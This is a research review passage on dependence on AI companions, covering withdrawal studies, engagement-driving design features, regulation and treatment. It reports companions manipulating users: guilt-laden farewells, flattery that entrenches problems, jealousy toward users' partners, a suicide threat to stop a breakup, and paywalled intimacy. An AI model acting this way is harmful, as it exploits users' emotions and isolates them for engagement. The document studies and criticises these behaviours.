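In late 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then ended it for them altogether. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that some users were highly distressed by losing access. Because the company reduced chat time in steps, the ban could have been an excellent opportunity to study withdrawal if researchers had collected daily mood ratings starting before the first limit.

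### Nineteen disruptions compared

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a pattern across platforms. They compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or ended a companion service, and had enough data to analyse 19. They used software to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between 90 days before and 14 days after each change. For comparison, they tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa over the same periods.

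Their model can be written, slightly simplified, as

y = a + bt + cX + D(θ + ψt)

Here y is the amount of distress in a forum on day t, counted from the disruption. The forum's usual level is a, its existing trend is b, and cX adjusts for changes in the comparison forums. D is 0 before the disruption and 1 from that day on, so θ is the immediate jump in distress and ψ is the change in trend that follows.

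On average, the odds that a post showed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. These changes are small. If 5% of posts had shown anxiety before, about 5.5% would have afterwards. The figure for suicidal expression is also uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. There was no clear average jump in loneliness or depression.

The extra stress then faded. In log-odds, the jump was 0.056 and the change in trend was −0.0038 a day, so the increase would disappear in about 15 days:

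0.056 / 0.0038 ≈ 15

Withdrawal could fade over two weeks, but so could annoyance, and the estimate of the trend is imprecise.

Reactions were stronger when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. The increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than after milder changes, and the increase in loneliness was 35% larger. This would be expected from either grief or withdrawal. The increase in loneliness was also 49% larger when the company gave users no practical help with the transition. Such help included letting users export old conversations, which might let someone rebuild a companion elsewhere, but it also included refunds and farewell sessions, and 19 cases are too few to separate their effects.

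Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had already provoked complaints, so their averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update. Their results also describe forums rather than individuals. If contented users stay quiet while a few anxious ones post ten times a day, the share of anxious posts rises even if most users feel fine.

### Do people switch and feel better?

Some people move to another companion. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app, around the time it shut down. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Lai recounts that users tried to recreate the companion when they thought it could be moved, and grieved when they thought it was bound to the app. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 popular posts in a Reddit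 community for people with AI partners. Some members had successfully moved a companion to a new model, while others found it almost impossible.

Users' efforts to rebuild the same character suggest grief more than withdrawal, since someone in withdrawal should be content with a new character. But a rebuilt character may also soothe them more than a new one would, because its replies already suit them.

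None of these studies measured distress before and after the switch, so there is no decisive evidence for withdrawal. There is no decisive evidence against it either, because nobody has shown that an equally soothing replacement fails to help. For now, the best support for withdrawal comes from individual accounts, such as that of a user in Shen and colleagues' study who kept reinstalling an app for relief. But this user went back to the same app, so we can't tell whether they were in withdrawal or missed that particular companion. The same uncertainty applies to people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who felt sad about parting from a warm chatbot.

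### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and randomly assigned them to stop for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and their emotional state didn't change significantly. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended, by 0.16 standard deviations. Heavy daily users benefited about as much as light ones. If stopping generally caused withdrawal, the 14-day group should have felt worse, with the largest effect among heavy users.

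There was no sign of a rebound in use afterwards either. Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference, so the reported reduction may partly reflect how people wanted to see themselves. But a rebound should have appeared in at least one of these measures.

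This is good evidence that giving up ChatGPT doesn't cause lasting distress in the average user. It tests companion users only weakly, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and a fifth had never used AI socially. The trial could just about detect an average change of 0.10 standard deviations. If one participant in ten relied on ChatGPT for comfort, their mood would have had to fall by a whole standard deviation to move the average that far:

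0.10 / 0.10 = 1

The recruitment also screened out some of the people most likely to suffer. All participants had agreed to stop for $40 a week, and someone who can't face an evening without their companion would probably have asked for more or refused. The money could also have persuaded people to put up with some discomfort. Participants in the 14-day group earned $80 if they complied, compared with $5.71 for the single day. They were less likely to drop out before the final survey (14% against 26%), and 81% of those who reached it had complied fully.

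The study could also have missed a brief withdrawal. The one-day group was abstaining too, so the two groups had little reason to differ on the first day. The first full comparison of mood came about three days into the break. Participants rated their emotional state in daily surveys, but the published day-by-day results cover socialising and work, not mood.

In the second week of Deng and colleagues' study, participants lost access to the role-play platform, which is the closest thing to a trial break among companion users. There was no clear sign that their distress rebounded, but they had been assigned to chat for only a week, which is very little time to become dependent.

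### The missing experiment

A better test would start with adults who have used a companion for comfort on most days for at least six months. After a week of normal use, researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups for two weeks. The first group would keep using their companion as usual, the second would go without any companion, and the third would have theirs replaced by one with a similar manner but no shared history.

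All participants would rate their distress several times a day, answering separate questions about irritation and about missing their particular companion. The likely patterns differ enough to tell apart.

| | Withdrawal | Missing one companion | Old loneliness returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion | Distress rises, peaks and starts to fall during the break | Distress rises | Distress rises and stays up |
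| New companion | Little rise | Distress rises almost as much | Little rise |

With 130 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference between any two groups would be about 0.35 standard deviations, according to the formula used earlier for the chatbot trials. Repeated ratings would make smaller differences detectable. For a baseline, the experiment would still need some participants whose mood researchers had measured before they first used a companion.

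A trial that asks people to take a break from their companion would be most informative in the users it could harm most. After Replika's change in 2023, forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. A responsible trial would exclude people at high risk of suicide, but this would also exclude some of those most likely to have severe withdrawal. It would need to preserve every companion and its memories, offer human support, and let anyone return at once without losing their payment. An early return would be a useful result, especially if distress had been rising beforehand. High payments would attract more dependent users, but could also pressure people into a break they would otherwise have refused.

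A gentler version would recruit only people who already want to quit and randomly assign half to quit now and half to quit in two weeks, with the second group serving as the comparison while they wait. But people who want to quit may already find their companion less soothing than other users do, so even if they stopped easily, other users might not.

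## Which product features would strengthen the loop?

A product can strengthen the relief loop by making each session more soothing, by adding to the distress that brings people back, or by weakening their other sources of comfort. In the worked example, more relief alone made Joan's habit firmer, but her use escalated only when her distress also grew or her other sources of comfort also weakened. A companion that makes people feel guilty about leaving should therefore worry us more than one that is merely kind. The best experiments tested messages that delay a goodbye. They show that design can prolong a session, but people seem to have stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

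| Feature | Part of the loop it would act on | Evidence about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Instant replies at any hour | Learning, because relief follows use so quickly | Theoretical, with some users' accounts |
| Warmth and agreement | Relief; agreement may also prolong the distress | Experimental |
| Unpredictable replies | Learning, because the habit survives disappointments | Theoretical |
| Notifications and messages the AI sends first | Trigger | Observational |
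| Memory and personalisation | Relief, and distress at losing the companion | Positive in users' accounts; little effect in experiments |
| Manipulative farewells | Length of the session | Experimental |
| Claims of need and criticism of other people | Trigger and escalation | Observational |
| Paywalls at emotional moments | Unclear, because they also delay relief | Observational |

### Comfort within seconds

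The sooner a reward follows a behaviour, the more strongly it tends to reinforce it. A standard formula from research on delayed rewards is

value = relief / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures how steeply waiting reduces the value. Suppose Joan's sister can lower her distress by 6 points but takes an hour to ring back, while the app lowers it by 4 points almost at once. If k is 1 per hour, the call is worth 3 and the app is worth 4, so Joan opens the app even though her sister helps more. Some of her distress will also have passed by the time her sister rings, which leaves the call less to relieve.

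*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026), a university's account of the Reddit study by Shen and colleagues, suggests that chatbots are addictive partly because they grant almost any request instantly and with little effort. The Reddit posts are consistent with that, but people who feel addicted can't easily tell which feature is responsible. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of reply speed by randomly delaying a companion's replies.

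In an earlier 2025 paper, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon proposed four potentially addictive patterns in chatbot interfaces: unpredictable replies, text that appears word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. They compared the word-by-word display to the graphics of a slot machine, since both signal that a reward is coming. The display is also meant to let people start reading before the reply is finished. In the posts that Shen and colleagues later analysed, users mentioned instant feedback and agreeable replies, which gives some support to two of the patterns.

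### Warmth and agreement

Warmth increases the relief. In the loneliness experiment described earlier, a caring companion reduced loneliness about four times as much as a formal assistant, so under the learning rule it should produce a much stronger habit. But more warmth doesn't always increase attachment, which peaked at a moderate dose in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

A companion's agreement can also soothe people, but it may keep their problems going. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.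 Another woman turned to her companion more because it always said that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong.

Flattery from a chatbot during a quarrel probably feels good, but it does nothing to end the quarrel. In experiments published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair it and more willing to use the chatbot again. This is some of the best evidence that one feature can both bring people back and prolong the distress that prompts use. The experiments didn't follow people for long enough to show whether they became dependent.

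### Why a companion is a poor slot machine

Writers often compare chatbots to slot machines, which pay out on a variable schedule. A schedule is the rule for which responses earn a reward. A pigeon on a continuous schedule gets food every time it pecks a key, while a pigeon on a variable schedule gets food after an unpredictable number of pecks. Once the food stops, the pigeon on the variable schedule keeps pecking for much longer.

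One reason is that a run of failures means less when failure is common. If a companion comforts Joan nine times in ten, three useless sessions in a row should happen only once in a thousand runs of three, so she would soon suspect that something had changed. If it comforts her one time in three, three failures in a row are quite ordinary:

(2/3)³ ≈ 0.30

She would have little reason to give up, because the fourth session might work.

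Shen and Yoon argue that chatbots resemble the variable case because they word each reply differently. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) add that a company could make replies more random to keep people engaged. They list 37 "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, that could appear in chatbots, based on research on other technologies. The list is therefore better evidence that these designs are possible than of their effects on people.

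But replies can vary in wording without varying in reward. Most pulls of a slot machine win nothing, whereas a companion answers every message, usually kindly. Vasiliu draws a similar contrast between social media, where feedback is unpredictable, and chatbots, which give "guaranteed and immediate responses". If companions create dependence, their reliability is the more likely reason.

The comparison works better in two special cases. Some apps let users ask for another version of a reply, and Pete might do this repeatedly, hoping for a better line from the vicar's widow. A companion could also be affectionate on some days and cold on others. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI boyfriend who angrily blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. Nobody has tested whether such inconsistency makes a habit harder to break than steady kindness does.

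### Messages that arrive first

In the smoking studies, cues predicted lapses better than bad moods did. A notification is a cue that a company can send at any time. It could prompt someone to open the app before they feel distressed, or offer relief just as they start to feel low.

The available figures suggest that unprompted messages draw users back to a modest degree. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users answered 96 of 428 unprompted messages from a companion (22.4%) within an hour, compared with 72.6% of its ordinary replies. This comparison is biased against unprompted messages, because ordinary replies reach people who are already chatting. At the 22.4% rate, one unprompted message a day would start about one and a half conversations a week. But some of those users would have opened the app anyway, and only randomly withholding messages could show how many.

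This companion was also unusually restrained. It generated 56,289 possible messages but sent fewer than 450, mostly because a filter rejected messages that repeated a recent theme. A companion that sent more messages might bring people back more often, or might annoy them into turning notifications off.

Streaks should strengthen a daily routine more than the link between distress and use, because they would bring Joan back on good days as well as bad ones. Joshi and colleagues describe a Replika feature that rewards people for logging in every day for a week. The reward schedule is entirely predictable, and part of its effect probably comes from people not wanting to lose a streak. The routine could still do harm if it replaced other ways of spending her evenings.

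### Does being remembered matter?

Memory could increase relief because Joan wouldn't have to explain who her sister is before complaining about her. It also makes a companion harder to replace, since a new one would start without those memories. Chen and Hiniker's participants often described this effect. One felt that her companion genuinely cared because it brought up small details she had mentioned days before. Another said she grew closer to hers as it learned about her, until it was "more than a tool".

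Experiments give less reason to think memory is important. Personalisation had little effect in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. *Where the Evidence Lives* found that the people who talked to the companion most lost the largest share of what it had stored about them. Their heavy use evidently didn't depend on the companion remembering everything, though they may not have noticed what was missing. A month may also be too short to show an effect, since memory seems likely to matter most after a year, when there is a shared history to lose. If so, it probably affects grief more than day-to-day relief.

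### When people say goodbye

The strongest evidence on any single feature is about what companions say when people try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. A language model played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. It did this 200 times on each app, and two people classified the 1,200 replies to its goodbyes.

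In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were implying that the companion would suffer, pressing for an answer, hinting at something the user would miss, describing physically holding the user back, and carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

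The researchers then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one randomly chosen reply. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 |
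| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

The paper's headline finding is that engagement, measured in messages, rose by up to 14 times. The largest effect on time was 82 seconds, which is small for one evening, but the replies clearly changed what people did.

Afterwards, people rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of "one more thing" kept people talking. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, perhaps to tell the chatbot off, but not why they stayed longer. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the effect. People gave these ratings after the extra conversation, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the differences in behaviour.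 Many people also replied just to be polite. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, 43% replied courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

None of this shows that the tactics strengthen the relief loop. The participants weren't seeking comfort, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The study also measured how long they stayed, not whether they came back the next evening. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the grabbed arm, so needy or threatening messages may drive people away. The hint of "one more thing" scored 43, about the same as the neutral reply, so it looks like the least risky tactic for a company. But HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the same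 research, reports that curiosity kept fewer people talking when they saw the message as manipulative.

A companion can also keep a conversation from reaching a goodbye. Chen and Hiniker's participants said their companions ended nearly every message with a question. When one man said his companion's words had made him feel better, the companion immediately asked him to describe the feeling. Joan's first conversation lasted forty minutes, although her chest had loosened after ten.

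### Guilt as a second loop

Most of the distress in the relief loop comes from outside the chat, such as from a cancelled plan, but a companion that claims to need its user can create new distress. Suppose a half-hour chat lowers Joan's distress from 6 to 2 on the ten-point scale, and she says goodnight. The companion says it will be lonely without her, and guilt raises her distress to 4. She stays another ten minutes to reassure it, and her distress returns to 2. She goes to bed no calmer than if it had just said goodnight, but she has learned that staying makes the guilt go away.

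This second loop is also negative reinforcement, and it could affect Pete, who wasn't upset to begin with. It could also resemble withdrawal, because stopping causes the distress and resuming relieves it. Other comforts may not relieve that distress. Calling her sister might relieve Joan's loneliness, but it wouldn't reassure a companion she believes she has abandoned.

Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described something close to this. One man told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. After her companion's emotional farewell, another woman began to doubt her decision to delete the app. The deletion process may add to the pressure. Neuroscience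 News reports that Character.AI warned people closing their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared".

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who couldn't face his companion after realising that its existence depended on him. The paper's argument about where such feelings lead is openly speculative. The farewell experiment, where guilt didn't explain the results, may not contradict it, because those participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt usually needs a relationship, and nobody has run the same experiment with people who have talked to one companion for a year.

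Some companions also criticised or competed with the people in users' lives. When one woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side. Another woman's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. If such messages made people less willing to turn to friends or family, they would remove the alternatives that keep a habit from escalating.

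The interviews show that companions behave in these ways, but not how often they do or what effect it has. The sample was small, at sixteen people, and the researchers approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Coercion can also end a relationship. When one woman tried to break up with her companion, it threatened suicide, which left her too scared to try another.

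### Paying at a bad moment

If Joan values her companion most after an argument, a company will earn most by asking her for money then. Paying would bring relief, so she could learn to pay when upset. But a paywall also delays relief and charges for it, which should weaken the habit in anyone who refuses to pay. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who use the AI boyfriend on the app Soul, found that interruptions turned moments of care into transactions and damaged trust.

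Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence of companies targeting people when they are vulnerable. A simple message limit can still affect people most at those times, because they tend to send more messages when they are upset. The woman whose AI boyfriend blocked her quickly used up her free daily messages whenever they argued, and then had to pay to make up with him.

Other practices look more deliberate. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, describe companions that sent unrequested voice messages, captioned with a remark about how intimate it felt, and locked them until the user paid. *Playing Games with My Heart* found that every companion app it evaluated used its own virtual currency, which makes spending harder to track. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) argues that these companies' real product is continuity, since people must keep paying to keep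 the relationship. Letting a subscription lapse would then feel like a loss, even if the conversations no longer helped.

### How this happens without a plan

These effects can arise without anyone intending them. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of which reply is better, and these judgements reflect how a reply feels at the time. Suppose Joan complains about her friend, and one reply takes her side while another suggests ringing the friend. If users like her usually prefer the first, training will make that kind of reply more common, even if the second would have left them better off over the following week. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

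Product tests can have the same effect. A company gives two versions of a companion to random groups of users and keeps the one that people use for longer. Usage time can't distinguish a companion people enjoy from one they feel bad about leaving. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

Revenue adds to the pressure, but how much depends on how people pay. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about 3 US cents per hour of use and could earn five times as much with advertising. If Joan went from thirty minutes a night to ninety, annual revenue from her would rise from about $5 to $16 at the current rate, or from $27 to $82 with advertising. These figures are averages, and the incentive to prolong conversations is stronger when a company sells advertising or charges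 per message. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for the additional hour and costs more to serve, so subscriptions reward the company for keeping customers.

Muldoon and Parke argue that companies can therefore profit by prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve. This is a theoretical argument about incentives. De Freitas and colleagues report that companion apps lose many of their users over the long run, which is evidence against companies being very good at prolonging loneliness. A small group could still be dependent even if most users leave.

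Some manipulative messages probably come from fiction. Chatbots learn from stories about jealous lovers, and users write many of the characters themselves. The companion that threatened suicide was based on a character in a novel who had a mental illness. But the gap between 59% for PolyBuzz and none for Flourish suggests that companies have considerable control over how often their chatbots send such messages.

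### What companies say, and what warmth is worth

Companies present their products as caring. Replika's slogan is "The AI companion who cares", and Flourish calls itself a "24/7 Wellness Buddy". OpenAI said in August 2025 that it doesn't judge ChatGPT's success by time spent, and introduced reminders to take a break. Joshi and colleagues object that the reminder has a large black button for "keep chatting", while the option to stop is small, plain text reading "This was helpful".

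The companies' best defence is that the comfort is real. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) accepts that some users become less lonely, but says the features that make companions supportive also carry the risk. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that his family didn't understand him, but his companion seemed to. He thought the help with his mental health was worth the $40 he paid. Another participant, who was lonely while travelling, felt better when her companion recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there, even though she knew it had made the story up.

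Making companions colder would take this comfort away from everyone, including the many users who show no sign of dependence. Users wouldn't lose that comfort if companions stopped pleading with them not to leave or complaining about their boyfriends. In the farewell experiment, people who received the hint of "one more thing" stayed longest, but in a repeat of the test with another 1,160 people, the hint didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation any more than a plain goodbye did.

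## Which designs, rules and treatments would weaken the loop?

The best way to weaken the relief loop is probably to give people another source of relief that works as quickly as the companion. A short pause before the companion opens also looks promising. The strongest evidence for both comes from studies of drug and phone use, so it may not carry over fully to companions. Several new laws rely instead on reminders during long sessions, but similar reminders have had little effect on gamblers.

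### Before the companion opens

The simplest way to weaken the trigger is for the companion to send fewer messages. In a 2019 experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, people who received their phone notifications in three daily batches felt better and more in control of their phones than people who received them as usual. People who received none felt more anxious. A companion could similarly send at most one message a day, at a time the user chose. But most of the notifications in the experiment probably came from people, and the study doesn't show whether batching reduces use of any particular app.

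A short delay has better support. In 2023, David Grüning and colleagues studied one sec, an app that makes people wait a few seconds before opening an app they want to use less, then lets them cancel. The 280 users in the study cancelled 36% of their attempts to open those apps. By the sixth week, they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. They had chosen to install one sec, and people who don't want to cut down might wait and open the app anyway.

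The wait itself is probably not what helps. By the formula for delayed rewards, the 4 points of relief that Joan gets from her companion are still worth 3.99 after a ten-second wait. To reduce their value to 3, the same as her sister's call, the app would have to make her wait 20 minutes:

4 / (1 + 1/3) = 3

A second experiment by Grüning and colleagues fits this reasoning. The option to back out reduced use more than the delay did, and a message asking people to reflect had no clear effect. Asking Joan on screen what she needs may therefore achieve little unless the screen also offers her something else to do, such as ringing her sister.

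Speeding up the alternative would help more. The sister's call was worth only 3 because it came after an hour. If she rang back within ten minutes, it would be worth more than the app:

6 / (1 + 1/6) ≈ 5.1

A 20-minute wait could also be dangerous for someone who opens a companion because they are thinking about suicide. Even a ten-second pause should show a crisis number and let people skip the wait with one tap.

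### During the conversation

Reducing a companion's relationship-seeking behavior should reduce both the relief and the attachment. Companies may lose fewer users than they fear, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew to like the cold chatbots more over the weeks.

In October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT should not encourage an exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. On difficult test conversations, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. This shows that a company can change how its chatbot responds to signs of reliance, but it doesn't show whether users then become less dependent.

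A companion could also help with the problem behind the distress. When Joan's friend cancels, the companion might comfort her for a few minutes and then help her write a message suggesting another date. If the friend agrees, Joan has less to be upset about on Thursday, so the companion's help weakens the trigger as well as relieving her distress.

Research on friendship suggests why comfort alone may not be enough. In 2007, Amanda Rose and colleagues followed 813 children and teenagers for six months. Girls who spent a lot of time going over problems with a friend grew closer to that friend but also became more depressed and anxious. Boys who did this grew closer without the added distress. A companion that keeps asking Joan how she feels about the cancelled plan could have the same effect on her.

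Steering people towards others is riskier. If a companion suggests too early that Joan call a friend, she may feel that it is trying to get rid of her. The suggestion is also useless to someone who has nobody to call, and it could be harmful if the nearest person is an abusive partner. Asking who, if anyone, has helped before would be safer.

### Goodbyes, breaks and limits

The easiest measure is to have the companion say "goodnight" instead of pleading with users to stay. This would spare them the guilt without taking away any comfort.

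Reminders during a session have been less effective. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths reported on an online casino that showed players a pop-up after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Players stopped there in 0.67% of sessions when the message was plain, and in 1.39% when it compared them with other players and corrected common false beliefs about gambling.

Forced breaks can backfire. In a 2016 experiment by Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues, students who had to take an eight-minute break from computer blackjack craved the game more than those who had no break. A break in the middle of a conversation about a bad day might be even harder, because the person would have to wait while upset.

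Limits seem to work better when people set their own. In a 2022 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues let people choose daily limits for apps such as Instagram and Facebook, and this cut their use by about 16% over 12 weeks. In a 2023 study, David Zendle and colleagues analysed seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that China's 2019 limits on gaming by minors had reduced heavy play. But their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a change among minors.

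A useful limit for Joan might be a time of night instead of a number of minutes. If she decides in the morning that the app should close at eleven, she makes the choice while calm and protects the sleep that affects her mood the next day.

### Ending a companion safely

Some endings are necessary, such as when a company closes or a user decides to stop. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to find about 86,500 Reddit posts that seemed to discuss the end of a companion, then read roughly 800 of them. People who thought the change was reversible often spent a long time trying to restore the old companion. One user described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain" in which they rebuilt their companion from saved conversations and it failed again. People who had chosen to end the relationship were more likely to move on.

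One of these people set firm rules with the help of a different, non-romantic AI assistant, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. This person thought it mattered most that they "did not stay alone" with the experience. Choosing to leave may have helped, but people who are ready to leave are also more likely to make that choice.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues turned these findings into four design principles. Companions should offer a clear ending, help people look ahead as well as mourn, treat role-play as practice for real conversations, and direct people towards human relationships. In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, which suggests from the start that it won't last. When the user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app invites them to consider finishing. It then reviews what they have learned and helps them write to someone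 they know.

Nobody has yet tested whether these designs help. One mock-up fits the findings poorly because the companion proposes the ending, whereas the people who coped best had made that decision themselves. A lonely user could easily take the proposal as a rejection.

The more practical suggestions are easier to support. Companies could announce changes early, keep the old model available alongside the new one for a while, and let people export their conversations. These steps would probably ease grief more than withdrawal.

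### What the rules require

Several governments and companies now have rules that bear on dependence, though few address it directly. California has *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). New York has one law for users of all ages, *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025), and a stricter one for minors, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has national rules, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

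| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires that bears on dependence | Link it could weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | A reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Escalation |
| New York, existing law | Everyone | A notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | Relief, if the notice makes the comfort less convincing |
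| New York, from January 2027 | Under-18s | No simulated relationship, flattery, unprompted emotional questions or encouragement to isolate oneself; no use of personal information from earlier sessions | Trigger, relief and escalation |
| China, since July 2026 | Everyone, with stricter rules for minors | No pandering that induces dependence and damages real relationships; a warning when someone seems dependent; a reminder every two hours; no obstructing exit; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Relief and escalation |
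| Character.AI, since November 2025 | Under-18s | No open-ended chat | All five, by removing the companion |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | ChatGPT users | No encouraging exclusive attachment; safety tests for emotional reliance | Relief and escalation |

Existing laws in California and New York also require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. That could save lives, but it doesn't address dependence. An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have done more. It required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of maximising engagement, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law has no such clause. California has since gone further for children, with new laws signed in September that limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social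 media*). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The reminders would miss most of the loop. Even on her worst evening in the worked example, Joan uses the app for 90 minutes, so she would stop before a two-hour or three-hour reminder appeared. Someone who opened a companion for ten minutes twenty times a day might never see one either, although frequent short visits distressed Starr's ducklings the most.

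Supporters hope that a "not human" notice will weaken attachment. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts this. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that such reminders could instead hurt isolated people, by pointing out that the one who comforts them isn't real. If that makes them lonelier, the reminder strengthens the trigger for using the companion. A notice at the start of the day is probably safer than one in the middle of a painful conversation.

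New York's new law regulates chatbot behavior much more extensively. It covers general assistants as well as companion apps, and violations can cost up to $25,000 each. The ban on unprompted emotional questions would stop a companion from prolonging every chat by asking how the user feels, but it could also stop a chatbot from asking a teenager who seems miserable what is wrong. The memory rule bars a chatbot from using personal matters it learned in an earlier session, so it couldn't ask whether a quarrel the user mentioned two days earlier had been settled. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that the law's broad terms make it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends".

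China's rules come closest to addressing the loop. They forbid companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, and they apply to adults too. They also ban companies from obstructing users who try to leave, which covers the manipulative farewells. The requirement to warn dependent users is harder to carry out well, because most of the alarms from a dependence detector would probably be false in ordinary use. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) notes that the required safety assessments don't score emotional dependence separately.

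The rules have already done serious harm. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, closed their user-built characters around 15 July, about ten days after announcing it. Users publicly mourned the characters, some of which imitated dead relatives. The rules require notice before a service closes but set no minimum period. Smaller apps kept running, so people could move to a service with weaker safeguards. Character.AI's ban on under-18s, which distressed some users, raises a similar problem.

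A company that must remove a companion would do better to phase it out over months and offer human support to the heaviest users. But a slow phase-out leaves a harmful product available for longer, so a company that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm should remove that behaviour at once, even if users grieve for the old version.

### Treatment

Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment specifically for problematic chatbot use. He suggests borrowing from treatments for problematic social media use and other internet problems, including cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and mindfulness. These are a reasonable starting point, but a treatment for excessive scrolling may not suit someone who feels that giving up a chatbot is like leaving a partner.

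In CBT, Joan and a therapist might begin by recording what happened before each session with the app, how she felt, what she expected it to do and what it did. They could then test her belief that a quiet evening without it would be unbearable. If relief is driving her use, the record should show where to intervene. If she mostly opens the app when she feels fine, they may need to look for another cause.

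The most closely related strong evidence comes from gaming. In a 2019 trial by Klaus Wölfling and colleagues, 143 men with internet or gaming addiction were assigned to CBT or a waiting list. About 69% of the CBT group recovered, compared with 24% of the waiting-list group. People on a waiting list may put off changing until their treatment starts, so the comparison probably overstates the therapy's effect. The trial also doesn't show that CBT worked by weakening a relief loop.

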